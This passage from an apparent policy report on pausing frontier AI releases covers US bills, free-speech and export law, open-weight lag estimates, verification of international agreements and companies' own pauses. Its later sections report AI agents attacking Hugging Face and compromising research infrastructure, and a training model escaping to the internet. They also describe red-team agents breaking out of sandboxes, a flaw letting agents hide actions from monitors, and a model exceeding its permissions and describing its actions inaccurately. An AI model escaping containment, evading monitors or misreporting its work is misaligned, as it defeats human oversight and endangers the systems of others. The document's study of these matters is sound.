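A disclosure law can give a voluntary promise some legal force. Under SB 53, California can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation for failing to follow its own published framework. If the framework says the developer will not release a model before completing certain tests, releasing it early would break the law. The developer could change the framework first, though it would have to publish its reasons. A $1 million fine is also small for a developer that earns billions.

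### The bills in Congress

The US federal government had no law in early December 2026 that required approval before a frontier model's release. President Trump's June executive order set up voluntary reviews, as Roll Call (2026) reported. Officials finished the framework for these reviews by 1 August but did not publish it, according to Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (2026). Several bills would go further:

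| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act | Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main power | Commerce could suspend a model's development, release or internal use | Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown | No release unless the developer takes part in federal testing |
| Trigger | Imminent catastrophic risk | A serious incident outside testing | Any planned deployment of a covered system |
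| Daily penalty | Up to $10 million for defying an order | Up to $20 million for defying an order | At least $1 million |
| Position in early December 2026 | In House committee, with a rewrite under way | In House committee | Introduced in the Senate in September 2025, not law |

The FRONTIER Act, from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It would license outside evaluators rather than models or their developers. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), every developer with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire a licensed evaluator. The evaluator would see unredacted records and have to alert the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours of finding an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could release a model without the evaluator's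 approval.

The Secretary could then issue an emergency order against a frontier developer of any size. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, so consecutive orders could keep a model off the market for 135 days before the government needed a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Commerce would have to state its reasons and what would end the restriction, an explanation Anthropic lacked in June.

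The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would permit a release if the benefits outweighed the catastrophic risk, a much looser standard than Harris's. But the bill is stricter than most assessments of marginal risk in one respect: a developer could discount dangerous information only if the public can already get it from "a source other than a foundation model". The developer could not excuse a dangerous answer by pointing to an earlier model that gives the same one. This would prevent the problem that Özcan and colleagues identified, in which each release makes the next look safer.

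The AI Kill Switch Act, from Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, is a poorer fit for a release pause, partly because it would exempt open-weight models. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that it would cover a system only if training cost over $100 million and an operator had earned at least $500 million from it the year before. A new model would have no earnings from the year before, so on that description the bill would not cover it at release. The bill also excludes incidents during structured testing, and the attack on Hugging Face began in a test.

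The third bill, from Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal, comes closest to requiring evaluation before deployment. The Energy Department would run the tests, and a developer that refused to take part could not release its model. However, the bill sets no score a model must reach. The Sanders and Casar bill would require actual approval, as part of a much wider halt.

Bills that don't pass by 3 January 2027 will lapse when the new Congress begins. Lieu wants his bill passed before then. Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act so that states could keep stricter laws, but she had not released the text by late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that she may proceed without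 him. Democrats will control both chambers from January, but they will have neither the 60 Senate votes usually needed to end debate nor the two-thirds majorities needed to override a veto by Trump.

### Whether publishing weights is free speech

Any American law that stops a company from publishing weights will face a First Amendment challenge. Courts are especially hostile to prior restraints, which prevent publication instead of punishing it afterwards. The closest precedents come from the 1990s, when the government required export licences for encryption software.

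Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written. In May 1999 a panel of the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit ruled in his favour by two votes to one. It held that source code, the form of a program that people write and read, can express ideas, and that the government's licensing rules for encryption were an unlawful prior restraint because they gave officials too much discretion and applicants too little access to the courts. But the panel stressed that it was not treating all software as speech. The court later withdrew the opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case. The government then loosened its rules and the larger panel never ruled, so *Bernstein* is not binding precedent.

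Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website and challenged the licensing rules that applied to them. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code. The court added that because code also performs functions, the government may regulate it under a more lenient test. A rule must still serve an important interest unrelated to suppressing ideas and restrict no more speech than necessary. The court did not decide whether the licensing rules passed this test, and sent the case back because the rules had changed. A year later, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, the Second Circuit accepted that code was speech but still upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs.

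Model weights are harder to defend as speech than source code, because people don't write them line by line and can't read an argument in billions of numbers. They are more like a compiled program, which only a computer reads. A developer could reply that researchers study weights to learn how models work, and that the Supreme Court treated sharing data as speech in *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011). No appeals court has settled whether model weights are speech.

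If a court applied the test from *Junger*, its ruling would depend heavily on how the pause was designed. A 90-day order with a prompt hearing, against one model that had shown dangerous hacking skills, would have a reasonable chance of being upheld. Harris's original pause on all new unsecured models would be much harder to defend, since it would cover many that nobody had shown to be dangerous. The FRONTIER Act's time limits and court review would also help, because the lack of such protections troubled the judges in *Bernstein*.

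Weights fit the definition of exportable technology better than hosted access does, but export regulations pose a separate obstacle because they generally exempt software available to the public without restriction (15 C.F.R. § 734.7). A developer could argue that posting its weights for everyone takes them outside the rules. Commerce might answer that its letter arrived before publication, when the exemption did not yet apply. Because the exemption is only a regulation, Commerce could also amend it, as it did years ago for some encryption software. The developer's main remaining defence would then be the First Amendment.

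The government could try sanctions law instead, but according to the Harvard Law Review, that would have an even weaker legal basis. The sanctions statute bars controls on "informational materials", a limit that export law lacks.

### When rivals agree to wait

Companies could avoid the speech problem by pausing voluntarily, since the First Amendment restrains only governments. But the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement between competitors to hold back new products restricts supply. A customer or a rival could sue for three times its losses. This risk applies only to agreements, so a company can pause alone, as Anthropic did in November, and another may independently choose to do the same.

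Arguing that competition is dangerous is a weak defence in an antitrust case. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that bidding would lead to cheap and dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition was bad for safety, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. Courts would give OpenAI and Anthropic the same answer if they defended an agreement to delay releases simply by arguing that racing to release models is dangerous. The companies would do better to defend a shared testing standard that leaves each of them free to decide when to release, since courts usually weigh the benefits of such standards against their harm to competition.

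The government can reduce the antitrust risk without a new statute. Companies can ask the Justice Department to state in advance whether it would challenge a plan, although its answer would not stop private lawsuits. The Defense Production Act goes further by giving companies an antitrust defence for voluntary agreements that the government approves and supervises for national defence. A law that required every developer to pause would remove the risk, because companies obeying it would not be making an agreement. This is one practical reason to prefer Amodei's proposed legislation to the shared limits that OpenAI suggests.

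### A company that plans to publish tomorrow

Suppose an American company announces on Monday evening that it will publish a new model's weights on Tuesday morning. Outside testers believe the model would be about as good at hacking as Astra if its refusals were removed.

| Who might act | Instrument | How soon | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department | An "is informed" letter | Monday night | The exemption for published software, and free speech |
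| Justice Department | A request for a temporary court order | A day or two | It needs a law that the release would break |
| European Commission | An evaluation, then a request under Article 93 | Probably weeks or months | The copies would already exist |
| California | Fines for breaking disclosure rules | After publication | No power to stop the release |
| The site hosting the file | A refusal to carry it | Monday night | The company can use another site |

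The Commerce Department's export controls are the only government tool likely to work in time. A company that wilfully breaks export law risks a criminal fine of up to $1 million per violation, and its executives risk up to 20 years in prison. If Commerce sent a letter restricting a release, most companies would delay it, even if their lawyers thought the letter was unlawful. A company could sue, but Congress has exempted export decisions from most ordinary judicial review of government agencies, so it would have to argue that Commerce had exceeded its authority or violated the Constitution. A judge might suspend the letter within days or leave it in force for months.

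The Justice Department would have a harder time enforcing a pause. In March 1979 it persuaded a federal judge to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about how hydrogen bombs work. The judge issued the first order within a day of the request, and the ban lasted six months, until others published similar information and the government dropped the case. But the Atomic Energy Act specifically restricts information about nuclear weapons, and no comparable statute covers an AI model that is good at hacking.

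If the FRONTIER Act were in force, Commerce could issue a provisional order on Monday night. It could skip advance notice only if the danger were too urgent to allow it, and a release due within hours would probably qualify. The government would have 45 days to test the model and support its case.

All of this assumes that the company announces its plans. If it posts the weights without warning, people will have copies before the government can respond. California lets a developer publish its safety report when it releases a model, and the FRONTIER Act would do the same. The bill counts publishing an existing model's weights as a "substantial modification" that requires a new risk assessment, but it would not make the developer wait for officials to read it. A rule requiring 30 days' notice before publishing a frontier model's weights would give the government time to act and be easier to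 defend in court than a ban.

### What would settle the question

American law is uncertain mainly because no company has fought an order through the courts. In one appeal, a court could decide whether publishing weights counts as speech, how strict a test the government must meet, and whether Commerce can block publication despite the exemption. In a second case, about a hosted model, a court would have to decide whether a foreigner who sends a prompt receives an export. Congress could answer the export question sooner by passing a law that names hosted access and published weights. It cannot decide the speech question, but it could write a rule that is easier to defend in court, one that defines the danger, requires advance notice and sets a deadline for the government to prove its case.

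Europe has clear legal power to enforce a pause, but it is uncertain how enforcement would work in practice. The first contested order under Article 93 would show how long the Commission takes to evaluate a model and whether a large American developer obeys. With open weights, the Commission would have to finish its evaluation before the developer publishes them. It receives early notice of large training runs, so this is possible if it starts testing before the developer is ready to release.

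## Whether a pause can hold across borders

An American order binds American companies but doesn't stop a Chinese company from publishing a model that anyone in the world can download. In June 2026, within days of the order that took Fable 5 offline, the Chinese developer Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model with a permissive licence. Lawfare reports that Z.ai promised access without borders in its marketing. GLM-5.2 did not replace Fable, and CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged it significantly less capable at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models. But a national pause gains time only until a foreign developer publishes a model as good as the ones being held back.

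### How far open-weight models trail

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) compared two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with older closed models. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, puts the open models four to seven months behind, down from six to ten for most of 2025. Each model had five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, the hardest of which usually require ten years' experience in security. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February.

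AISI also tested the models on "The Last Ones", a simulated company network where the full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than a closed model that was seven months older and not among the best at hacking, so its lag on this test was longer than the headline range. AISI treats the simulated networks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them.

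Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, measured general ability by combining many tests into one index. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model available and looked for the latest date on which the best closed model was not clearly better. The average gap was four months. This method favored open models, because it counted one as level if it came out ahead in at least 5% of statistical resamplings of the scores. When Epoch required the open model's actual score to be higher, the gap grew to six months. Even six months may be too short, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and leading companies don't release all their best models. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag in cyber abilities alone at six to seven months.

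All these figures measure past lags. A five-month lag means that open models have just reached where the frontier was five months ago, and they may need much longer to reach where it is today. AISI saw some of its largest jumps ever in April 2026, from Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and warns that its estimate can't be used to predict when open models will match them.

Kimi K3 nearly matched the leading American models in general performance that July but was still far behind at hacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32% on a test of turning known browser flaws into attacks, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. The leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder. They gained full control of the target on about 20 of the 41 flaws, while Kimi K3 did so on none.

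Most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese. Hedlin lists Z.ai's GLM-5.3, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Alibaba's Qwen3.8. A US-only pause on publishing weights would not apply to these models.

### What a twelve-month pause gains

Suppose an American company finishes a model on 1 January and plans to publish its weights, but the government makes all American developers wait a year. Chinese developers are five months behind and don't slow down, so one of them publishes an equivalent model around 1 June. The pause has given the public five more months before a model this capable is available. For the remaining seven months, the American model stays unreleased even though people can download the Chinese one.

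The gain from the pause is smaller if the American company had planned only a hosted release. The Chinese open-weight model would be released in June either way, so the pause would delay only the risks of the hosted version.

Both cases assume that Chinese progress doesn't depend on American progress. To relax that assumption, let P be the length of the pause in months, L the usual lag, and r the rivals' speed during the pause as a fraction of their normal speed:

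months gained = the smaller of P and L ÷ r

If rivals keep working at normal speed (r = 1), the gain is five months, as before. If they work at half speed without new American models to learn from, they need ten months to produce an equivalent. At 40% of normal speed they need 12.5 months, so the year-long pause ends before an equivalent appears. When rivals slow down, a pause on hosted models also gains some time, because it delays the open-weight copy.

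r is probably below 1, because Chinese developers distil American models and use methods that American researchers discovered. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, puts the raw American lead at four to eight months but estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if the United States halted. That implies an r between about one third and two thirds. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, expect an American pause to gain only around six months. If they are right, the second half of a one-year pause would achieve nothing. Neither estimate comes from observing rivals during a pause.

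A release pause might slow distillers more than it slows the American developers whose models they copy. Those developers would keep improving their models internally, while distillers could query only the older ones. The Decoder suggests that distillation may help explain Kimi K3's poor cyber results. One plausible reason is that hosted American models refuse many requests for help with cyberattacks, which leaves distillers fewer good answers to copy.

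A pause would achieve less if the model were stolen. AI Futures Project says American companies are far from being able to keep out a determined state. If spies copied the held-back model in February and their government let a company publish it, the pause would have delayed its release by about a month.

A five-month lag is long enough to fix a lot of software but not to develop and stockpile a vaccine. AISI describes the lag as preparation time for defenders who have access to the best closed models. A pause that also denied defenders access to those models would waste some of that time. Defenders would need the time. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates, for roughly $1,000 each.

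### Where export controls can still act

Export controls govern what leaves a country, so American controls have little to act on when a Chinese company publishes its own weights. The Biden administration's rule of January 2025, which the Trump administration later rescinded, restricted exports of the weights of some very large closed models but left open-weight ones out. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. Several of these come before publication:

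| Point of control | What the US government can try | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and the machines that make them | Refuse licences for sales to China | Smuggled chips, and chips already there |
| Chips rented through the cloud | Require licences or identity checks | Foreign cloud providers with their own supply |
| Hosted American models | Block foreign users | Users who hide behind someone else's account |
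| Publication by an American developer | Order it to wait for a licence | Developers in other countries |
| Weights already online | Press American sites to remove them | Every copy someone has downloaded |

Cloud access was an early gap in export controls. American Action Forum's *AI Export Controls* describes how Chinese companies could use restricted chips remotely, without importing any. The Remote Access Security Act would close that gap but is not yet law.

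In the formula, chip controls lower r. Developers with fewer chips can train fewer large models and run fewer experiments, so they take longer to catch up. Just Security argues that such controls may provide time but can no longer determine who leads in AI, since open models spread innovation around the world. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained V4-Pro with about 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly a seventh of its speculative figure for GPT-5. A developer can evidently get fairly close to the frontier with much less computing power.

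Controls on chips do even less to stop people from using a published model. A chip shortage won't stop a criminal who needs only one copy, though it might limit a government that wants to run a million. AISI estimated that one long run of DeepSeek V4-Pro on its simulated networks cost $1.19, compared with about $85 for Opus 4.6. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the performance of frontier models within a year or less.

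### What an agreement would have to verify

If national measures buy only months, a longer pause needs China's agreement and a way to check that both sides are keeping to it. Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, have drafted such an agreement. They want to prevent superintelligence, perhaps for decades, so their plan restricts training and research as well as release. A coalition led by the United States and China would set three levels:

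- **Below 10²² operations:** anyone may train a model without permission.
- **From 10²² to 10²⁴:** developers need approval, and inspectors monitor the training.
- **Above 10²⁴:** nobody may train a model.

The upper limit on training compute is the one Miotti and Wasil proposed in 2023. DeepSeek V4-Pro used nearly ten times that amount. People could keep using existing models but could not train new ones like them.

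To enforce the limits, the coalition would have to know where the world's AI chips are. New chips are fairly easy to track because few companies make them. Existing chips are harder to track, and governments would look for them using sales records, electricity use, whistleblowers, intelligence work and short-notice inspections. Nobody would be allowed to keep more computing power outside a monitored site than 16 Nvidia H100 chips provide, which were worth about $500,000 in total in 2025. At monitored sites, inspectors would check whether the chips were running old models or training new ones. The inspectors would need physical access until engineers could build tamper-resistant monitoring into the chips.

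If each chip performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, a cluster at the 16-chip limit would reach 10²² operations in about a week and 10²⁴ in about two years. Someone could therefore train a small model in secret, but training a banned one would take a long time or many more chips.

That protection weakens as training becomes more efficient. Scher and colleagues cite a trend in which the computing needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. After three years, a run of 10²⁴ operations could achieve what takes 2.7 × 10²⁵ today, well beyond V4-Pro. They therefore want to ban research that would make general AI models more capable, and to check compliance through interviews and whistleblowers. This is the most troubling part of the plan, because inspectors can count chips much more easily than they can prove that none of several thousand researchers has shared a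 forbidden idea with a colleague.

The plan has other weak points, most of which Scher and colleagues acknowledge. Countries outside the agreement could catch up within a couple of years. Inspectors might learn commercial or military secrets, and governments might misuse powers to track researchers. Because the chips would still exist, a country that openly quit the agreement could start a large training run quickly, leaving the others little time to respond with sanctions or harsher measures. Future methods might also gain more capability from running a model than from training it, and limits on training would not cover those gains.

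A joint pause on releases alone would be easier to monitor, since a developer can't make weights public in secret. But a government would notice a forbidden release too late to stop it. Each government would therefore need the other to require advance notice of releases, test each model and block any that failed. Both sides could still train any model for their own use.

### Starting with domestic rules

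*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement from July, has 1,386 signatories who work at frontier AI companies, including Amodei, Pachocki and Google DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg. Without calling for a pause, it asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for controlling the pace of automated AI research, because no company or country wants to slow down alone. Ilya Sutskever, who runs the developer Safe Superintelligence, commented that this "works only if it is done internationally" and that doing it badly could make things worse.

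AI Futures Project responded with a plan that starts at home. It offers four options, from the simplest to the most demanding:

1. Stop improving frontier models for a while, for example by making companies spend all their computing power on serving customers.
2. Reserve at least 70% of computing power for customers and 25% for safety research that companies must publish.
3. Let companies use AI in their research only if they finished training it at least nine months earlier.
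4. Set a maximum level of risk, which independent assessors would estimate for each company.

The government would choose between the second and the third. The first is almost the reverse of a release pause, since customers would keep their access while development stopped. The group prefers the fourth, but its example is alarming because it would allow each of three companies a 1% risk of irreversible AI takeover per month, a combined risk of about 40% over 18 months. The group considers this an improvement on the 75% it uses for development at full speed. Both figures are illustrative, and an assessor would struggle to tell a 1% risk from a 3% risk.

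The argument for going first is stronger than the estimates of time gained suggest. An American programme would train auditors and reveal which rules companies can evade. China might copy it, and if it didn't, the United States could speed up again before losing its lead. But a rival that expected this might wait, and a government that feared falling behind might abandon the rules after a few months. The group accepts that domestic rules could gain at most about a year, whereas an international agreement might gain decades.

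### Washington and Beijing

When American executives called for a slowdown in September 2026, Beijing accused them of following a "Cold War playbook", TechRadar reported. Its foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that "malicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance. Amodei had written that a Chinese lead in AI would gravely endanger the United States and the world. A proposal to slow down that also aims to preserve an American lead looks to Beijing like an attempt to keep China in second place.

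Even so, at a summit between Trump and Xi in Washington later that month, the U.S. and Chinese governments agreed to hold talks on AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the dialogue would meet by November, according to the White House. China's foreign ministry described regular exchanges on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. Neither account mentions limits on training or release.

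Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that for the channel to work, each country must first require its own companies to report serious incidents, and the two must then agree which ones to pass on. An AI agent breaking into the other country's systems would be an obvious candidate. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the summit's modest results might already be close to the most the relationship would allow.

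US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the dialogue with China was now established and that he expected the two countries to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. A joint pause on releases would need shared testing methods, but agreeing on those methods would still fall far short of agreeing to pause.

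### What would settle whether a joint pause is possible

The easiest experiment would be for American and Chinese government testers to evaluate the same open-weight model, with its refusals removed, and compare their results. Because the model is already public, neither side would have to reveal any secrets. If they couldn't agree on how dangerous it was, they would have little hope of agreeing about a model that a company had not released.

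Inspections need a trial too. Each country could open one data centre to the other's inspectors, who would count the chips and try to work out which were training models. The hosts would secretly use some of the chips for a forbidden training run. If the inspectors missed it even with access to the building, an agreement on training limits would not be ready. Finding hidden sites would be harder, and intelligence agencies are unlikely to publish how well they do it.

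Researchers could also measure r directly by repeating the AISI and Epoch tests while American companies hold models back. If Chinese progress slowed sharply, a national pause would provide more time than the present lag suggests, and Beijing would have more reason to negotiate over access to American models. If it didn't slow, Washington would gain little by pausing alone for more than a few months.

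The hardest question to settle is whether either government would stop one of its own companies to uphold an agreement. In August, Abdullahi reported in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* that Z.ai was delaying publication of GLM-5.3's weights while it finished safety work, a small sign that Chinese developers can wait. But Z.ai chose the delay and decided when it ended. Much better evidence would be China ordering a developer to hold back an open-weight model that had failed a test both countries accepted, and the United States ordering a company in California to do the same.

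## What AI companies' own pauses have achieved

Governments have rarely stopped an AI model, but AI companies have held back or suspended their own work several times since 2019. In nearly every case, the company that paused also decided when to resume.

### Holding models back, 2019 to 2025

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a passage in convincing prose, but withheld the full version, fearing that people would use it to write misleading news stories, impersonate others and mass-produce spam. It immediately released a version with 124 million parameters, followed by one with 355 million in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November. Researchers could therefore study each version before OpenAI released a stronger one.

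The full model's abilities soon became available elsewhere. In August, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two computer scientists from Brown University, published their own full-size copy, trained with about $50,000 of cloud computing.

OpenAI and its partners learned more about GPT-2 in those nine months. In a Cornell survey, people rated the credibility of the full model's text at 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter version, so the final stage added little credibility. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda. By November OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse, but that doesn't show that the delay prevented it. GPT-2 may never have been very dangerous, and some misuse may have gone undetected because spammers don't usually disclose which software they use. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*,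 a critical blog post, treats the warning about GPT-2 as the first in a long series of exaggerated ones, and notes that Dario Amodei led the research team that built the model.

In the summer of 2022, Anthropic had just trained its first Claude chatbot. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, held the chatbot back for more internal safety testing because he didn't want to start a race. About three months later, OpenAI started one by launching ChatGPT. TIME's *Inside Anthropic* estimates that Amodei's decision probably cost the company billions of dollars. He still suspected it was right, but called it "not totally clear-cut".

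Two delays in 2025 were much shorter. In February Anthropic's safety staff warned that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was almost ready for release, might help someone make biological weapons. Amodei delayed the launch while they tested it, although rivals were preparing their own models and he was closing a funding round that valued Anthropic at over $61 billion. After nearly a week the staff concluded the model was less capable than they had feared, according to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which relays Bloomberg's reporting. In July OpenAI postponed its open-weight model indefinitely for more safety checks. Sam Altman explained that the company could not take the model back once it was out, according to Rambler's *OpenAI снова отложила выпуск своей открытой модели ИИ*. OpenAI released it in August as gpt-oss.

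### Anthropic's pledge and its removal

In September 2023 Anthropic adopted its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sorted models into AI Safety Levels, each with stricter safeguards than the one below. Under the policy, Anthropic would not release a model that reached a level before the safeguards for that level were ready. It would also pause the training of more powerful models if its safety procedures fell behind.

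Anthropic loosened parts of the policy before it dropped the pledge. It had promised to define level 4, and the tests that would give early warning of level 4 dangers, before it had a level 3 model. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with level 3 protections but had not set out those tests in detail, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. Anthropic replied that it had already replaced the old rule in an October 2024 revision, and that its current policy defined the capability thresholds for level 4.

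Anthropic dropped the pledge in February 2026, in version 3.0 of the policy. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This exception applies when a pledge is most useful, because a company in a close race has the strongest reason to cut corners. According to Amodei, the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

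OpenAI had written a similar exception into its Preparedness Framework in 2025. The company did not rule out releasing a model that posed a critical risk if a rival had already released a comparable one, according to TechRider's *Manipularea și dezinformarea, eliminate de OpenAI din lista riscurilor critice*, which relays Fortune's reporting. In 2026 OpenAI promised to slow or stop work on any system it could not sufficiently safeguard, but it would judge for itself what was sufficient.

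### Four months without Mythos

Anthropic's longest hold on a model in 2026 began the same month it removed the pledge. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei later wrote on X that the company held Mythos back from February to June because of the model's abilities, and probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April and offered it only to selected organisations, which used it to find flaws in their own software. The security company Cloudflare ran it on more than 50 code repositories. On 2 June Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including power, water and healthcare providers, according to *Anthropic's Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift* (Eido Askayo, 2026). A week later Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with stronger safeguards, but the US government soon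 suspended it.

This was probably the best-used pause so far, because defenders could work with the model while most attackers could not. But an unauthorised group gained access on the day of the announcement, according to Tech Trenches. Anthropic was also not alone for long, since OpenAI's GPT-5.5 brought a large jump in cyber ability that same April.

### OpenAI's stops in July and August

OpenAI had begun pausing some internal work before it knew about its agents' attack on Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), employees were trying out a model trained to work on long tasks when it failed in ways that the company's tests before internal deployment had missed. OpenAI suspended their access and used the failures to build new tests.

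The attack prompted wider pauses. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, OpenAI shut down the service that ran code during training on 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It reviewed each kind of work separately before allowing that work to resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release.

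*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how OpenAI isolated untrusted code more strictly, cut risky work off from the internet and extended its monitoring. If the monitors flag a probable breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers, and said the new security had caused "great cost and delays". OpenAI moved safety research to the new systems first, and a significant number of Astra workloads were still waiting to move when it announced the changes on 18 August.

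On 14 August, Anthropic said in a report that it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards described there, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). But by the end of the month, Anthropic had disclosed suspensions of its own.

### Eleven days in September

OpenAI's new defences failed within weeks. On 20 September, a research model in training exploited a configuration error and reached a public chatbot, although it was supposed to have no internet access. The monitors raised an alarm after 15 minutes, but the run continued for about another two and a half hours, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. That exceeded the half-hour limit OpenAI had described in August for serious alarms. But OpenAI caught this escape itself, unlike the July attack.

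OpenAI then stopped training and testing its most capable models, and stopped all use of them with tools. The pause ended on 1 October, after 11 days, but OpenAI did not disclose this until 23 October.

To decide whether it was ready to resume training, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research environments. The agents used previously unknown software flaws and errors in OpenAI's settings to break out of isolated environments, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed what they had found before it restarted training. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI found no easy route to the internet that agents could use while hiding from its monitors.

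The exercise also benefited users of Brotli, a data-compression tool that many websites use. The agents found a serious flaw in it. Brotli's developers had fixed the underlying error in February without knowing it was a security problem, but they didn't release a new version until OpenAI told them about the flaw.

No outsider confirmed that OpenAI was ready to resume training. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research reported that they had found several new weaknesses in the company's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

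### The model OpenAI did not release

While training was paused, OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. This was a separate decision, since a different model had escaped in September. In tests, GPT-6.1 Astra sometimes did more than it was permitted to do, used outside tools when that was unsafe, and described its actions inaccurately. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that it was more deceptive than the version already on sale.

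The model had improved in that it was less likely to give up on difficult tasks. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between that persistence and staying within limits, and said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

OpenAI withheld a finished model because of poor test results, before it had hurt any customers. No company has come closer to the kind of release pause Harris wants. However, OpenAI set the standard itself and could lower it. It could also keep selling GPT-6 Astra, so it gave up an improvement rather than its main product.

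### Anthropic's suspensions and its six-week delay

Anthropic's own models carried out break-ins during security tests. One partner's test environment had internet access by mistake, and some sessions lasted between 10 and 34 hours. In the summer, after these break-ins, Anthropic suspended certain cybersecurity evaluations before release and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*.

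Anthropic planned the delay to its next model's pre-training, and Amodei said that no incident had caused it. The company moved dozens of people from training and running models to security, alignment and monitoring, and was moving well over 100 in total. It built restricted computing systems to protect its weights, fixed more than 18,000 internal security issues and replaced some outside software with its own, according to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*. Smaller experiments continued. Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January.

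On 26 October, earlier than most headlines suggested, Anthropic told investors in the filing for its share offering that it had delayed pre-training by more than a month. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside the company saw the original schedule or can check when training starts. It still believes that Anthropic rescheduled something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

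The separate hold on general releases also came at a convenient time for Anthropic, which had released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, three weeks before it announced the hold.

### The pauses compared

| Pause | Kind | What stopped | How long | What ended it, or would end it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | Release, planned | Publication of the full weights | Nine months | No strong evidence of misuse |
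| Mythos, 2026 | Release, planned | General access | February to June | Stronger safeguards, in Fable 5 |
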